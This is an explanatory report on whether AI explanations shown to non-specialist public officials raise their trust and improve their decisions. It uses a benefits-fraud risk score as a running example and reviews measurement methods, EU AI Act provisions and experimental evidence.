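# Do AI explanations raise non-specialist officials' trust, and does that trust make their judgements more accurate?

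## What is an AI explanation, and why is it given to officials who are not AI specialists?

An AI explanation is information shown alongside an AI system's output that is meant to show why the system produced it. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make these outputs understandable to people. Many AI systems learn statistical patterns from past records, and the resulting model can be so complex that even its developers cannot tell why it produced a particular output. Public agencies are interested in explanations because they use AI to help decide which benefit claims to check or which homes to inspect, and the people who act on the outputs are mostly caseworkers and inspectors with no training in how the systems work.

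This report uses an invented case as its running example. A benefits officer opens a claim and sees a risk score of 40, calculated by a model trained on past claims. The agency suggests a closer look at any claim that scores 35 or more, but the officer decides whether to investigate. An investigation takes staff time and may delay money that the claimant lives on, while leaving the claim alone may let an overpayment continue for months. If the officer sees only the score, this is AI-only support. An explanation is anything the agency adds to show how the score was calculated.

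### One score, five explanations

The agency could explain the same score in at least five ways.

| Type of explanation | What the officer sees |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Base value 20; undeclared income +15; address changes +10; steady employment −5; total 40. |
| Counterfactual explanation | Without the address changes the score would be 30, below the threshold of 35. |
| Similar past cases | Three earlier claims with much the same record, which scored 38, 41 and 43. Investigators found an overpayment in one of them. |
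| Readable points model | The scoring rule itself: start at 20, add 15 for undeclared income, add 10 for repeated address changes, subtract 5 for steady employment, consider investigating from 35. |
| Paragraph by a language model | "This claim scores above the usual level for a closer look, mainly because of income missing from the claim and several recent moves. Steady employment lowers the score." |

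Feature attribution is the most common format for explaining a single prediction, according to *Explainable machine learning for public policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2023). SHAP, outlined in *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), is one of the two most widely used methods for producing it. SHAP starts from a baseline prediction and measures how much the output changes when each input is added to those already included, averaged over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. The baseline and these average changes add up exactly to the output. For example, a baseline of 20 and average changes of +15, +10 and −5 give an output of 40.

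The averaging matters when inputs interact. In the officer's case the contributions add, so removing the address changes lowers the score by 10 points, to the 30 given in the counterfactual. But a different model could produce the same attribution. Suppose that address changes add 4 points by themselves and 16 with undeclared income, while undeclared income adds 9 by itself and 21 with address changes. SHAP would still report the averages, 10 and 15. Without the address changes, though, this second model gives 20 + 9 − 5 = 24, not 30. So an officer who reads "+10" as "10 points lower without it" will sometimes be wrong about the model, even though the attribution is correct.

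A more basic limit is that an attribution describes the model and does not show that its output is correct. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die and gave patients with asthma low risk scores. Explanations revealed this pattern, which the model had in fact learned but which was a poor guide to treatment. Asthma patients did well because hospitals routinely gave them more intensive care, and the model had no record of that care. An explanation can therefore be accurate even when the prediction is bad, and it helps only if the reader knows enough about the subject to see what has gone wrong.

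The counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the data that would have led to a different result. It shows the officer what the referral depends on. If the claimant moved three times because the council kept changing her temporary accommodation, the officer now knows that her score crosses the threshold only because of moves that had an innocent cause. The counterfactual describes only how the model calculates the score, and is not evidence that people who move less commit less fraud.

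Similar past cases are closer to how caseworkers already reason, and they are the only explanation in the table that includes what investigators found. But one overpayment in three claims is weak evidence about the fourth, and the software has to choose which earlier claims count as similar.

The points model looks almost identical to the attribution and has the same four numbers, but here the numbers are the calculation itself. The officer could redo it by hand, and no second method is needed to explain the model.

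The language model's paragraph is the easiest to read and the furthest from the calculation, because one system computes the score, another method computes the attribution, and a third turns the attribution into prose. Lukassen and colleagues tested how much the middle step contributes. They had three language models write 660 explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use, some with attributions from SHAP or from LIME (a method that fits a simple model around the single case) and some with only the forecast, the input values and figures on the forecasting model's performance. Language models then scored the texts on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.28 with either kind of attribution and 4.24 without. Attributions made a statistically significant difference on only one criterion, relevance to experts. Because the judges were language models, the result does not establish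 what human readers would think, let alone officials. It still gives a reason for caution, since a language model that has the inputs and the output can write a plausible account of the connection without any information about how the forecasting model connected them.

### Explaining a case and explaining a model

The attribution and the counterfactual in the table are local explanations, which concern only this claim. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour in general, for instance that undeclared income was the strongest factor across all of last year's claims. An official deciding one claim mostly needs local explanations. The manager who decides whether the agency should adopt the system needs global ones, and Amarasinghe and colleagues treat the two as separate uses with separate readers. Researchers disagree about how to classify explanations by example. Amarasinghe and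 colleagues class them as local, whereas Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, classes them as global, on the grounds that similar examples explain how the model behaves. The points model provides both kinds of explanation, because it scores every claim by the same rule.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some models, such as short scoring rules, small decision trees and simple linear formulas, are readable by design. For other models, developers apply a separate method after training to produce what researchers call a post hoc explanation. Post hoc methods let an agency keep a complex model, which may be more accurate, but they usually approximate what the model does, so someone has to check how faithful the approximation is. Readable models avoid that problem, but their developers must reduce the data to a handful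 of meaningful inputs. Amarasinghe and colleagues, who build such systems with governments, warn that this is particularly hard with the mixed records that agencies hold, such as jail bookings joined to ambulance calls and mental health files.

### Who reads the explanation

The officer in the example is a non-specialist only in that she has no training in machine learning. She may well have fifteen years of experience with benefit claims, and she has information the model lacks, such as which employers report wages late and make honest claimants look as if they had hidden income. Amarasinghe and colleagues call people in her position action-takers, and give social workers, health workers and employment counsellors as examples. Action-takers decide whether to intervene and how.

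Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, describe a mismatch between what data engineers provide and what decision-makers need. Data engineers can easily read importance plots but lack the knowledge that guides operational decisions, while subject experts often know little about the statistics. The engineers hand over a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have been transparent. The decision-makers want to know why one variable matters more than another, what would happen under a change they could actually make, and whether the data are reliable. In the benefits case, the attribution shows that undeclared income counts for more than address changes, but not why. The counterfactual predicts a change in the score, not a change in the claimant's conduct. None of the five explanations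 in the table deals with whether the income records are right.

Plain wording can do a lot for readers who don't know about AI, but no wording can supply knowledge of the subject. Amarasinghe and colleagues note that, in a police system that predicts which officers are at risk of misconduct, a commander can make sense of "a high number of investigations in the last 15 years" but can do nothing with "positive first principal component of the arrest code". Even with the clearer wording, a reader would need to know the subject to notice if the investigations all concerned parking. Subject knowledge also affects how far experimental results apply to officials, because a member of the public who judges benefit claims in an online study typically lacks both kinds of knowledge, while an official lacks only knowledge of AI.

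The claimant did not choose to use the system and has no decision to make with it. She wants to know why the agency is investigating her, whether the records are wrong, and what she can do about it, so an explanation that suits the officer may not suit her. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that a counterfactual for her must name something she can change, which rules out her age and, in this case, her having moved house. What agencies owe citizens is a question of legitimacy as well as accuracy.

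### The assumed chain

The usual argument for giving officials explanations is that an explanation helps them understand how an output came about, that understanding the output leads them to trust it, and that trusting it leads them to make better decisions. Few authors defend the whole argument in one place, but its parts are common. Amarasinghe and colleagues observe that trust is a recurring motive in work on explainable AI, and Paterakis and colleagues call insight into a system's reasons essential for fostering trust. Haag remarks that explanations are "frequently assumed to be beneficial", although experiments on how well people perform with them have produced conflicting results. Each step in the argument is a separate empirical claim that could be false even if the others are true.

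Researchers could test whether the explanation leads to understanding by asking the officer what the score would be without the address changes. She would have the same good reasons to answer 30 with either model, but she would be right with the additive model and wrong by six points with the second model above.

Understanding a score better can reasonably lower the officer's trust in it as well as raise it. Trust here means what she would report on a questionnaire, as distinct from reliance, which is what she does with the advice. Once she learns that three moves between council flats have added 10 points, she understands the score better and has a reason to trust it less. If explanations raised her trust in every case, they would be affecting it by some means other than informing her.

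More trust in a model's advice improves decisions only to the extent that the advice is accurate. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of a model that selects homes for lead inspection. Suppose 5% of all homes contain lead hazards, but 30% of the homes the model selects do. Inspectors who trust the list completely will do six times better than if they inspected at random, but they will still find no hazard in about seven of every ten homes they visit. To do better, they have to work out which entries to override. A general rise in trust does not help them do that, and it might hurt if it makes them less inclined to check the list. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore say that an explanation for the official who decides whether to intervene should help her determine when the model is wrong, so that she and the model together perform better.

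The links can also fail in other ways. An officer might trust a score more merely because reasons accompany it, without understanding them, or might use an explanation to catch an error without changing how much they trust the system. Evidence for a link in one group is also weak evidence for it in another. Amarasinghe and colleagues complain that developers mostly validate their methods on benchmark data and with stand-in users, often workers hired through Amazon's online marketplace Mechanical Turk, rather than with the people who will use them.

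### Where European law relies on the chain

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, writes parts of this reasoning into law. The European Commission's *AI Act* page justifies the law on the grounds that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged, for example in an application for a public benefit. The strictest duties relevant to explanation apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists the main high-risk uses, including systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits or to decide whether to reduce or reclaim them, so the officer's risk score would probably qualify. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, having a human take the final decision would not by itself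 exempt a system.

Article 13 obliges the provider, the company that supplies the system, to make its operation transparent enough for the deployer, here the benefits agency, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This makes understanding a design requirement, but the article does not prescribe attributions, counterfactuals or any other format for the information. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. This requirement rests on the idea that someone who understands a system will catch its errors. It does not depend on trust, and the article warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Article 86 lets a claimant ask the agency for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if a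 decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects on her. The agency would struggle to give that explanation if its own staff did not understand the score.

How much those staff must know about AI is less definite. This year's amendments include a new Article 4, under which employers must support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level of it (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, online edition of the amendments). The amendments do not change the wording of Articles 13 and 14. Deployers of high-risk systems must also still meet the more specific competence and training requirements of Article 26(2) (Mondaq, *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today*, 2026).

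Most of this does not bind anyone yet. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk requirements, including Articles 13 and 14, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. High-risk systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Article 86 was not postponed, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It is unclear what a claimant can do with it before December 2027, because the right depends on the system being high-risk, and the legislators also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

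## How are trust and judgement accuracy measured separately?

To find out whether an explanation raises trust, and whether the extra trust improves decisions, researchers need separate measures of what the officer thinks of the risk score, what she does with it, and whether her decision about the claim is right. Some studies measure one of these and report it as another, which may partly explain why their findings on explanations and trust conflict.

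### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, gave the usual definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. The benefits officer meets both conditions because she cannot know whether the claim contains an overpayment and will have to answer for her decision. An online participant who judges invented claims for a small fee has much less to lose, so the same answer on a trust questionnaire may be weaker evidence of trust when he gives it.

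Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, define reliance as adhering to or overriding the AI's recommendations, and argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. For example, an officer rushing to clear claims may follow a score she distrusts, and one who trusts the system may still override it because she knows the employer reports wages late. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, cite an older experiment in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

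Trustworthiness depends on how well a system performs, regardless of how much people trust it. In *AI Trust*, De Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues (2023) varied trustworthiness directly so they could check whether people's trust followed it. Their 215 online participants played a game in which an AI adviser recommended eating or avoiding each of 12 mushrooms. One version of the adviser had 96% accuracy on test data and the other had 60%.

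Some philosophers, as summarised by Scharowski and colleagues, argue that people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it, because trusting someone means accepting that they could betray you, and a machine cannot betray anyone. This objection has had little effect on how researchers measure trust, but it is a reason to interpret questionnaire answers cautiously, because an officer who says she trusts a risk score may be thinking of the agency that bought it.

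Overreliance means following advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. Lee and See use broader terms, misuse for relying on automation inappropriately and disuse for rejecting what it can do. Schoeffer and colleagues also apply overreliance and underreliance to totals, so that people over-rely if they follow the AI more often than it is right. An officer who follows 74 of 100 outputs from a system that is right 80 times under-relies by this measure, even if ten of the outputs she followed were wrong. From here on, this report uses the case-by-case meanings, so the same officer can both over-rely and under-rely.

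### Asking people whether they trust a system

De Brito Duarte and colleagues measured stated trust with a questionnaire. Participants rated the AI from 0 to 7 on eight traits (reliable, predictable, consistent, skilled, capable, competent, precise and transparent), and the researchers averaged the ratings. They also asked a single direct question about how much participants trusted the system. Scharowski and colleagues describe another scale, with 12 items that researchers also combine into one score.

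An explanation could raise average trust without making participants think the system is more reliable or competent, because "transparent" is one of the eight traits they rate and explanations are meant to make a system transparent. If an explanation moved that rating from 2 to 6 and left the other seven unchanged, average trust would rise by half a point. The single direct question avoids this problem, but one answer per person is a noisy measure.

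A questionnaire also does not show what people will do. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a conversational assistant with a graphical dashboard for industrial tasks, measures "intended reliance", participants' stated willingness to use the system for later decisions. This is closer to behaviour than a rating of competence, but it is still self-reported, and the study distinguishes it from observed acceptance of advice. People may also rate a system highly for poor reasons. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, notes that users can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

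### Watching what people do with advice

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the AI's output. Its weakness is that people may have reached the same decision without the AI. If an officer would have opened an investigation anyway because she spotted undeclared income in the file, her agreement with a high score is not evidence that she relied on it.

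Many researchers ask for a judgement before showing the AI's advice and again afterwards, then count how often people switch to the AI's answer. The switch rate depends on which cases are included in the denominator. Suppose an officer initially disagrees with the system on 20 of 100 claims and switches to its answer on 10 of those 20. She has switched in 10% of all cases, but in half of the cases where she disagreed. Raees and Papangelis describe the switch fraction as a share of all decisions, while Yao (2026), in *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, also analyses the disagreements separately.

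Schoeffer and colleagues object to the two-step procedure because people may cling to their first answer once they have given it, and because many real decisions do not begin with an independent judgement. The benefits officer, for example, sees the score as soon as she opens the claim. Even so, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed included an initial judgement, so most of this evidence comes from a situation slightly different from hers.

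When the judgement is a number, researchers can measure how far people move towards the advice. This is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If the officer first estimates an overpayment at 400 euros, the system's figure is 1,000, and she settles on 700, her weight of advice is 300 ÷ 600, or 0.5. Zero would mean that she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it completely. The measure is undefined when her first estimate equals the advice. A more serious limitation is that it does not measure accuracy. If the real overpayment was 500 euros, the advice increased her error from 100 euros to 200.

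Agreement and switching also don't show whether the person was right to follow the AI, so several research groups have tried to build correctness into the measure of reliance. The most common approach uses only cases where the person and the AI at first disagree and one of them is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the possible outcomes. If the person was wrong and the AI right, she should switch to the AI's answer. If she was right and the AI wrong, she should keep her own, and switching is overreliance. Researchers report the share of correct responses separately for each kind of disagreement, calling the first share relative AI reliance and the second relative self-reliance.

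These are better measures than raw switching, but they leave out cases where the person and the AI start with the same wrong answer. Explanations could matter in those cases. For example, an officer may at first suspect the claimant with three moves, as the model does, then change her mind after a counterfactual leads her to check the council's rehousing letters. In Raees and Papangelis's table of outcomes, neither of the two relative measures counts that correction.

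### When "trust" means agreement

Scharowski and colleagues use two 2019 studies to show how the word "trust" can mislead when studies measure it differently. Lai and Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine and found that certain explanations increased trust, which they defined as the percentage of cases in which people relied on the machine's prediction. Cheng and colleagues showed people how an algorithm decided on university admissions and found that explanations did not change trust as measured by a survey scale. Because the measures differ, both findings could be true of the same people.

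Questionnaire and behavioral measures of trust gave different results in one experiment. In the master's thesis *Should a machine be trusted?*, Jenytin (2021) had non-experts recruited through an online marketplace predict intensive-care bed use with help from an automated forecasting system. Explanations had a small but statistically significant effect on questionnaire trust, which was higher than in the control group for two of the explained systems and lower for the third. Participants given any of the three explanations switched to the system's forecast less often than the control group, but that difference was not statistically significant. Jenytin calls the questionnaire score "attitudinal trust" and the switching "behavioral trust", so someone summarizing the study without those adjectives could report either result as the effect on trust.

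De Brito Duarte and colleagues likewise call their agreement rate "behavioural trust", and Schoeffer and colleagues warn that many earlier studies treat reliance and trust as interchangeable. Anyone who reads that explanations increased trust therefore needs to check what participants did or answered.

### From following advice to being right

Judgement accuracy is the share of final decisions that match a known correct answer. For yes-or-no decisions, it can be calculated exactly from three quantities: p, the share of cases in which the AI is right; c, the rate at which people follow right advice; and w, the rate at which they follow wrong advice. The overreliance rate is w, and the underreliance rate is 1 − c.

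With only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong output automatically gives the right one. So there are two ways to decide correctly. People can follow right advice, which happens in a share pc of all cases, or reject wrong advice, which happens in a share (1 − p)(1 − w). Adding the two gives

accuracy = pc + (1 − p)(1 − w)

Suppose officers judge 100 claims with a system that is right in 80 of them, so p = 0.8. The invented rates below compare a bare score with two kinds of explanation, one that mainly persuades and one that helps officers notice errors.

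| | Right outputs followed (of 80) | Wrong outputs followed (of 20) | Total followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-only support (c = 0.80, w = 0.50) | 64 | 10 | 74 | 64 + 10 = 74 |
| Persuasive explanation (c = 0.90, w = 0.90) | 72 | 18 | 90 | 72 + 2 = 74 |
| Informative explanation (c = 0.90, w = 0.30) | 72 | 6 | 78 | 72 + 14 = 86 |

The persuasive explanation raises the number of outputs that officers follow from 74 to 90, which a study that measured only agreement would report as a large effect. But the officers are right exactly as often as before, because they accept eight more correct outputs and eight more wrong ones. The informative explanation raises agreement by only four cases but adds twelve correct decisions. Its row is also the only one in which the officers make more than the 80 correct decisions that the agency would get by always following the system.

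The general condition follows from the formula. For a given system, p stays fixed, so an explanation improves accuracy only if

p × (change in c) > (1 − p) × (change in w)

When the AI is right 80% of the time, a rise of one percentage point in following right advice offsets a rise of four points in following wrong advice. The persuasive explanation raises these rates by 10 and 40 points, so accuracy doesn't change (0.8 × 0.10 and 0.2 × 0.40 are both 0.08). Beating the AI alone is a stricter test, because the officers' correct overrides must outnumber their mistaken ones. With the informative explanation, they override 14 wrong outputs and 8 right ones. With only the score, they override 10 wrong outputs and 16 right ones, so the agency would have done better using the AI alone.

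Accuracy can also rise when people cannot tell right advice from wrong. They then follow both at the same rate, so c and w are equal. Schoeffer and colleagues show that expected accuracy then increases in a straight line with the amount of advice followed, as long as the AI is right more than half the time. In the 80% case, officers who went from following a random 60% of outputs to a random 80% would raise their accuracy from 56% to 68%, but the agency could reach 80% by telling them to follow every output. A higher accuracy score therefore does not by itself show that an explanation helped anyone catch an error.

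This is why studies need to report c and w, or something equivalent, as well as accuracy, and not just the total amount of advice followed. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, point out that if an AI is right in 66.7% of cases and people follow it in 66.7% of cases, their accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which cases they follow. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar separation using expected payoffs. It defines reliance as the probability of following the AI, and calculates the loss from following it too much or too little separately from the loss from failing to tell cases apart. Both losses are measured against a rational decision-maker who faces the same task.

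The formula applies only when rejecting the advice means choosing the opposite answer, which is not the case in many real tasks. In an experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online workers could either use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Those who chose more research had not yet given an answer that could be right or wrong.

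Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. If 5 in 100 claims contain an overpayment, an officer who never investigates is right 95% of the time but finds no overpayments. Wrongly opened investigations and missed overpayments also affect different people, so an agency would want to see the two kinds of error separately before concluding that an explanation improved judgements.

### What an experiment must include

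To isolate the effect of an explanation, an experiment needs a group that gets the same AI output without one. Comparing explained advice with no AI at all mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of the advice. In Yao's master's thesis experiment on judging short news items, participants who saw feature attributions all at once ended up agreeing with about 61% of the AI's wrong verdicts, as did participants who saw only the AI's verdict. Without the second group, readers might have blamed the explanation for that figure. Yao had few wrong verdicts per group, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

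The AI also has to be wrong sometimes for w to be measurable, and how often it is wrong affects the conclusion. Jakubik and colleagues' lending model was 85% accurate, but its recommendation was wrong in 4 of the 12 loan applications that each participant judged, an accuracy of 66.7%. There is a good reason for this, since at the model's real error rate each person would see fewer than two wrong recommendations on average. But if the invented rates for the bare score and the persuasive explanation applied here, replacing the score with the explanation would lower people's accuracy from 70% to about 63% in the experiment, and raise it from 75.5% to 78% in actual use, where the AI is right 85% of the time.

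A researcher who reports c and w separately can redo the calculation for any error rate, but the result holds only if people behave the same way at every rate, and they may not. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to over-rely on highly accurate systems and under-rely on less accurate ones. Participants in Jakubik and colleagues' study had also learned that the AI made mistakes, because it was wrong in one of three practice cases with feedback. To predict what will happen in an agency, it is therefore safest to use an error rate close to the real one, even though this requires more participants or more cases.

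Finally, measuring accuracy requires knowing the correct answer, which can be hard to establish. Jakubik and colleagues scored participants against an estimate of the best option because, in lending, the true outcome is observable only for the option the lender chose. Nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Benefit claims present the same difficulty. An agency learns whether there was an overpayment mainly in the claims it investigates, and it picks those partly because of their scores. Testing officers only on past investigations would leave out errors in claims that the system and earlier officers had not flagged. Investigating a random sample of claims, whatever their scores, would give a fairer set of answers, but it takes staff time and puts some claimants through an investigation that nothing in their file called for.

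### How many participants are enough

Researchers usually express the effect of an explanation as a standardised mean difference (SMD), which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals' scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate. SMDs let researchers compare effects on a trust scale from 0 to 7 with effects on the percentage of correct decisions, but they can obscure how small a change in accuracy is. If people judge 12 cases each and are right 75% of the time, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points. With that standard deviation, an SMD of 0.09 is about one percentage point of accuracy, and an SMD of 0.52 is 6.5 points.

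Small effects need large groups. Researchers commonly want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real, with the usual 5% limit on false alarms. For that, the true difference has to be about 2.8 times its own standard error (1.96 for the significance test plus 0.84 for the power). With n people in each of two groups, the standard error of the SMD is roughly the square root of 2/n. Solving for n gives

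people per group ≈ 15.7 ÷ SMD²

A study needs about 58 people per group to detect a standardised mean difference (SMD) of 0.52, and about 1,940 per group to detect an SMD of 0.09. Both values come from a meta-analysis of experiments on accuracy, so the range is realistic. With 58 people per group, a study would detect a true SMD of 0.09 only about 8 times in 100.

Most experiments are far too small to detect the lower value. The experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged 309 participants, which is enough to reliably detect an SMD of about 0.32 if they are split into two groups, and many studies have more than two. Jakubik and colleagues split 121 people into three groups in what they describe as a pilot study, which is enough to detect an SMD of about 0.63.

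This can create a false contrast between trust and accuracy. Suppose an explanation has a moderate positive effect on questionnaire trust and a small one on accuracy. A study with 60 people per group will probably find the rise in trust and miss the gain in accuracy, and someone summarizing it carelessly will report that trust rose while accuracy did not change. To show that accuracy did not change, the researchers would have to rule out any gain large enough to matter, which takes even more people. Recruiting enough crowdworkers is mainly a question of money, but recruiting enough officials may be impossible, since two groups of 1,940 would take 3,880 caseworkers away from their claims.

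## Do explanations raise trust, and does the way they are presented matter?

Explainability and trust tend to go together, but only loosely. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies from a search covering 2017 to 2024 and found an average correlation of 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect one. About 4% of the variation in trust is associated with variation in explainability, a figure found by squaring the correlation. Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in the abstract and weak in the results section. "Weak" is correct on the scale they use, where moderate starts at 0.3.

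If explanations caused the correlation of 0.196, their effect on trust would lie between the conventional marks for small and moderate, even though the correlation explains only four per cent of the variance. In an experiment with two equal groups, a correlation r corresponds to a standardised mean difference (SMD) of 2r ÷ √(1 − r²), which is 0.40 here.

The studies' results also vary widely around the average. About 78% of that variation is more than chance would produce (a figure called I²). Atf and Lewis estimate the variance of the true correlations, which I² does not measure, at 0.009, so the standard deviation is about 0.095. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between roughly zero and just under 0.4. For an agency that adds explanations to its risk scores, explainability and trust could therefore be almost unrelated, or the relation could be nearly twice as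 strong as the average.

It is also unclear which results went into the average. Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires. The other 30 used qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, which do not normally produce a correlation. Studies had to report statistics such as composite reliability, which describes how consistently several questionnaire items measure the same thing, to be included. This suggests that many of them were surveys in which the same people rated both how explainable a system was and how much they trusted it.

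### Why ratings of explainability are weak evidence

Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea, two thirds of them aged 20 to 30. Each respondent chose an AI system they had used and rated it on five-point scales. People who rated their system as more explainable also trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.53. But Rehman did not give respondents any explanations or record which system each person chose, so one may have been rating a chatbot and another a film recommender.

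A correlation like this can arise even if explanations do nothing for trust. Someone who already trusts a chatbot may be generous when asked whether it explains itself well, and someone who tends to tick "agree" will tick it for both questions. A system that works well may also get high marks for everything. Rehman's figures make it possible to check this last possibility, because respondents also rated how accurate their system was. Perceived accuracy had a correlation of 0.645 with trust and 0.545 with explainability. The correlation between explainability and trust among people who consider their systems equally accurate is then

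(0.527 − 0.545 × 0.645) ÷ √((1 − 0.545²) × (1 − 0.645²)) ≈ 0.27

About half of the correlation disappears once perceived accuracy is held constant. The other half may be due to the explanations, or to respondents' generosity and habits in ticking boxes, and further analysis of the same questionnaire could not separate these possibilities. Rehman therefore describes the results as associations rather than effects.

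A randomised comparison avoids these problems. Suppose the benefits agency randomly chooses which officers see reasons next to the score of 40 and which see only the score. The two groups will start out about equally trusting, and both will judge the same system, with the same error rate. If the officers who see reasons then report more trust than the others, and the difference is larger than chance would explain, the reasons must have caused it.

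When researchers vary the explanations, the results are mixed. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 papers published between January 2023 and June 2025, of which 20 dealt with explainability and had 285 participants on average. In some of these, explanations raised trust, particularly on complex visual tasks where a heatmap (a coloured overlay) marked the parts of an image that had influenced the AI. In others, trust did not improve, and giving people several types of explanation at once made the task more tiring. The review does not pool these results, so it gives no average to compare with 0.196. The results may differ partly because of how trust was measured, since 12 of the 33 papers did not define trust and 24 relied entirely on what people said about it.

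### Explaining right and wrong outputs

The experiment in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) resembles the officer's situation because participants had a file to read as well as a score. The 218 participants were German-speaking adults, 40% of whom said they had experience selecting job applicants. Each read six CVs for a post as an insurance and finance clerk, saw an algorithm's rating of the applicant's suitability, and then gave their own rating from 0 to 100%. For three applicants the algorithm's rating was accurate, meaning it matched the judgement of graduate students in organisational psychology. For the other three the researchers set it 40% too low.

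A random half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as the final grade and English skills, had pushed the rating up or down. When the rating was too low, the researchers distorted the chart in the same direction, so that English skills might be marked as a weakness for an applicant who spoke fluent English. They intended this to help participants, who could compare the chart with the CV and see that the algorithm had assessed the application wrongly.

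Participants trusted the algorithm less after inaccurate ratings (an average of 2.53 on a scale from 1 to 5) than after accurate ones (2.97). The charts made no detectable difference to trust. The correlation between having a chart and trusting the algorithm was −0.04. With 218 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.09, or from −0.35 to 0.19 as a standardised mean difference (SMD). The experiment could have missed a small rise in trust, but an SMD of 0.40, the size that the pooled correlation would imply, is well outside the interval.

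Participants who saw charts felt that they understood the algorithm better, but the charts did not change their trust in it. They rated their understanding at 3.04, against 2.58 in the group without charts (an SMD of about 0.55). In Rehman's survey, people who felt they understood their system also trusted it more, but this result suggests that increasing people's sense of understanding does not necessarily increase their trust.

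The charts changed how participants used the algorithm's ratings, but their answers to the trust question did not show this. When the algorithm was wrong, participants with charts kept their own rating closer to the algorithm's (an SMD of about 0.35), but the charts had little effect when it was right. Hunsicker and colleagues had predicted that the charts would help people notice errors. They found the opposite in an exploratory analysis, so the result needs confirming in a new experiment. The errors were also large and always in the same direction, which makes them easier to notice than the scattered errors of a real system. Still, an agency that tested these charts by asking its staff about trust would have concluded that they were harmless.

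### Counterfactuals, heatmaps and highlighted patches

A different format might have raised trust where the bar chart did not. In an older experiment, *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of explaining an AI that diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays. The 118 participants were online workers, and only eight had any experience in health care. One group saw counterfactuals, which were X-rays that software had altered just enough to reverse the AI's diagnosis. A second saw heatmaps made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that traces a neural network's output back through its layers to the parts of the image that mattered. The third saw the most influential patches of the image highlighted with LIME. No group saw a diagnosis without an explanation, so the experiment can only compare the formats with each other.

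To test understanding, the researchers asked participants to predict the AI's diagnosis for 12 X-rays. The counterfactual group did far better than the LRP group (SMD 1.47) and the LIME group (SMD 1.55). Differences in trust were much smaller. The counterfactual group trusted the AI more than the LRP group did (SMD 0.58), but not significantly more than the LIME group did, despite understanding it much better.

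The paper's statistics on the difference in trust between those two groups contradict each other, so the size of the difference is unclear. The printed test statistic (t = −0.29) would mean that trust was almost identical, while the printed p-value (0.07) would mean a gap of about half a standard deviation that narrowly missed significance. Even the larger gap would be only a third of the gap in understanding.

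Participants also had little basis for deciding how far to trust the AI. It was wrong on six of the 12 X-rays, but a layperson could hardly spot the errors, and after each answer participants learned what the AI had decided but not whether the patient was ill.

Medical professionals also seem to judge the clarity of an explanation separately from the competence of the system. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, 2024) describes an experiment by Naiseh and colleagues in which 41 physicians and pharmacists judged chemotherapy prescriptions. The participants found counterfactuals and similar past cases easier to understand than the other explanation formats, but they did not consider the system more technically competent when it used them.

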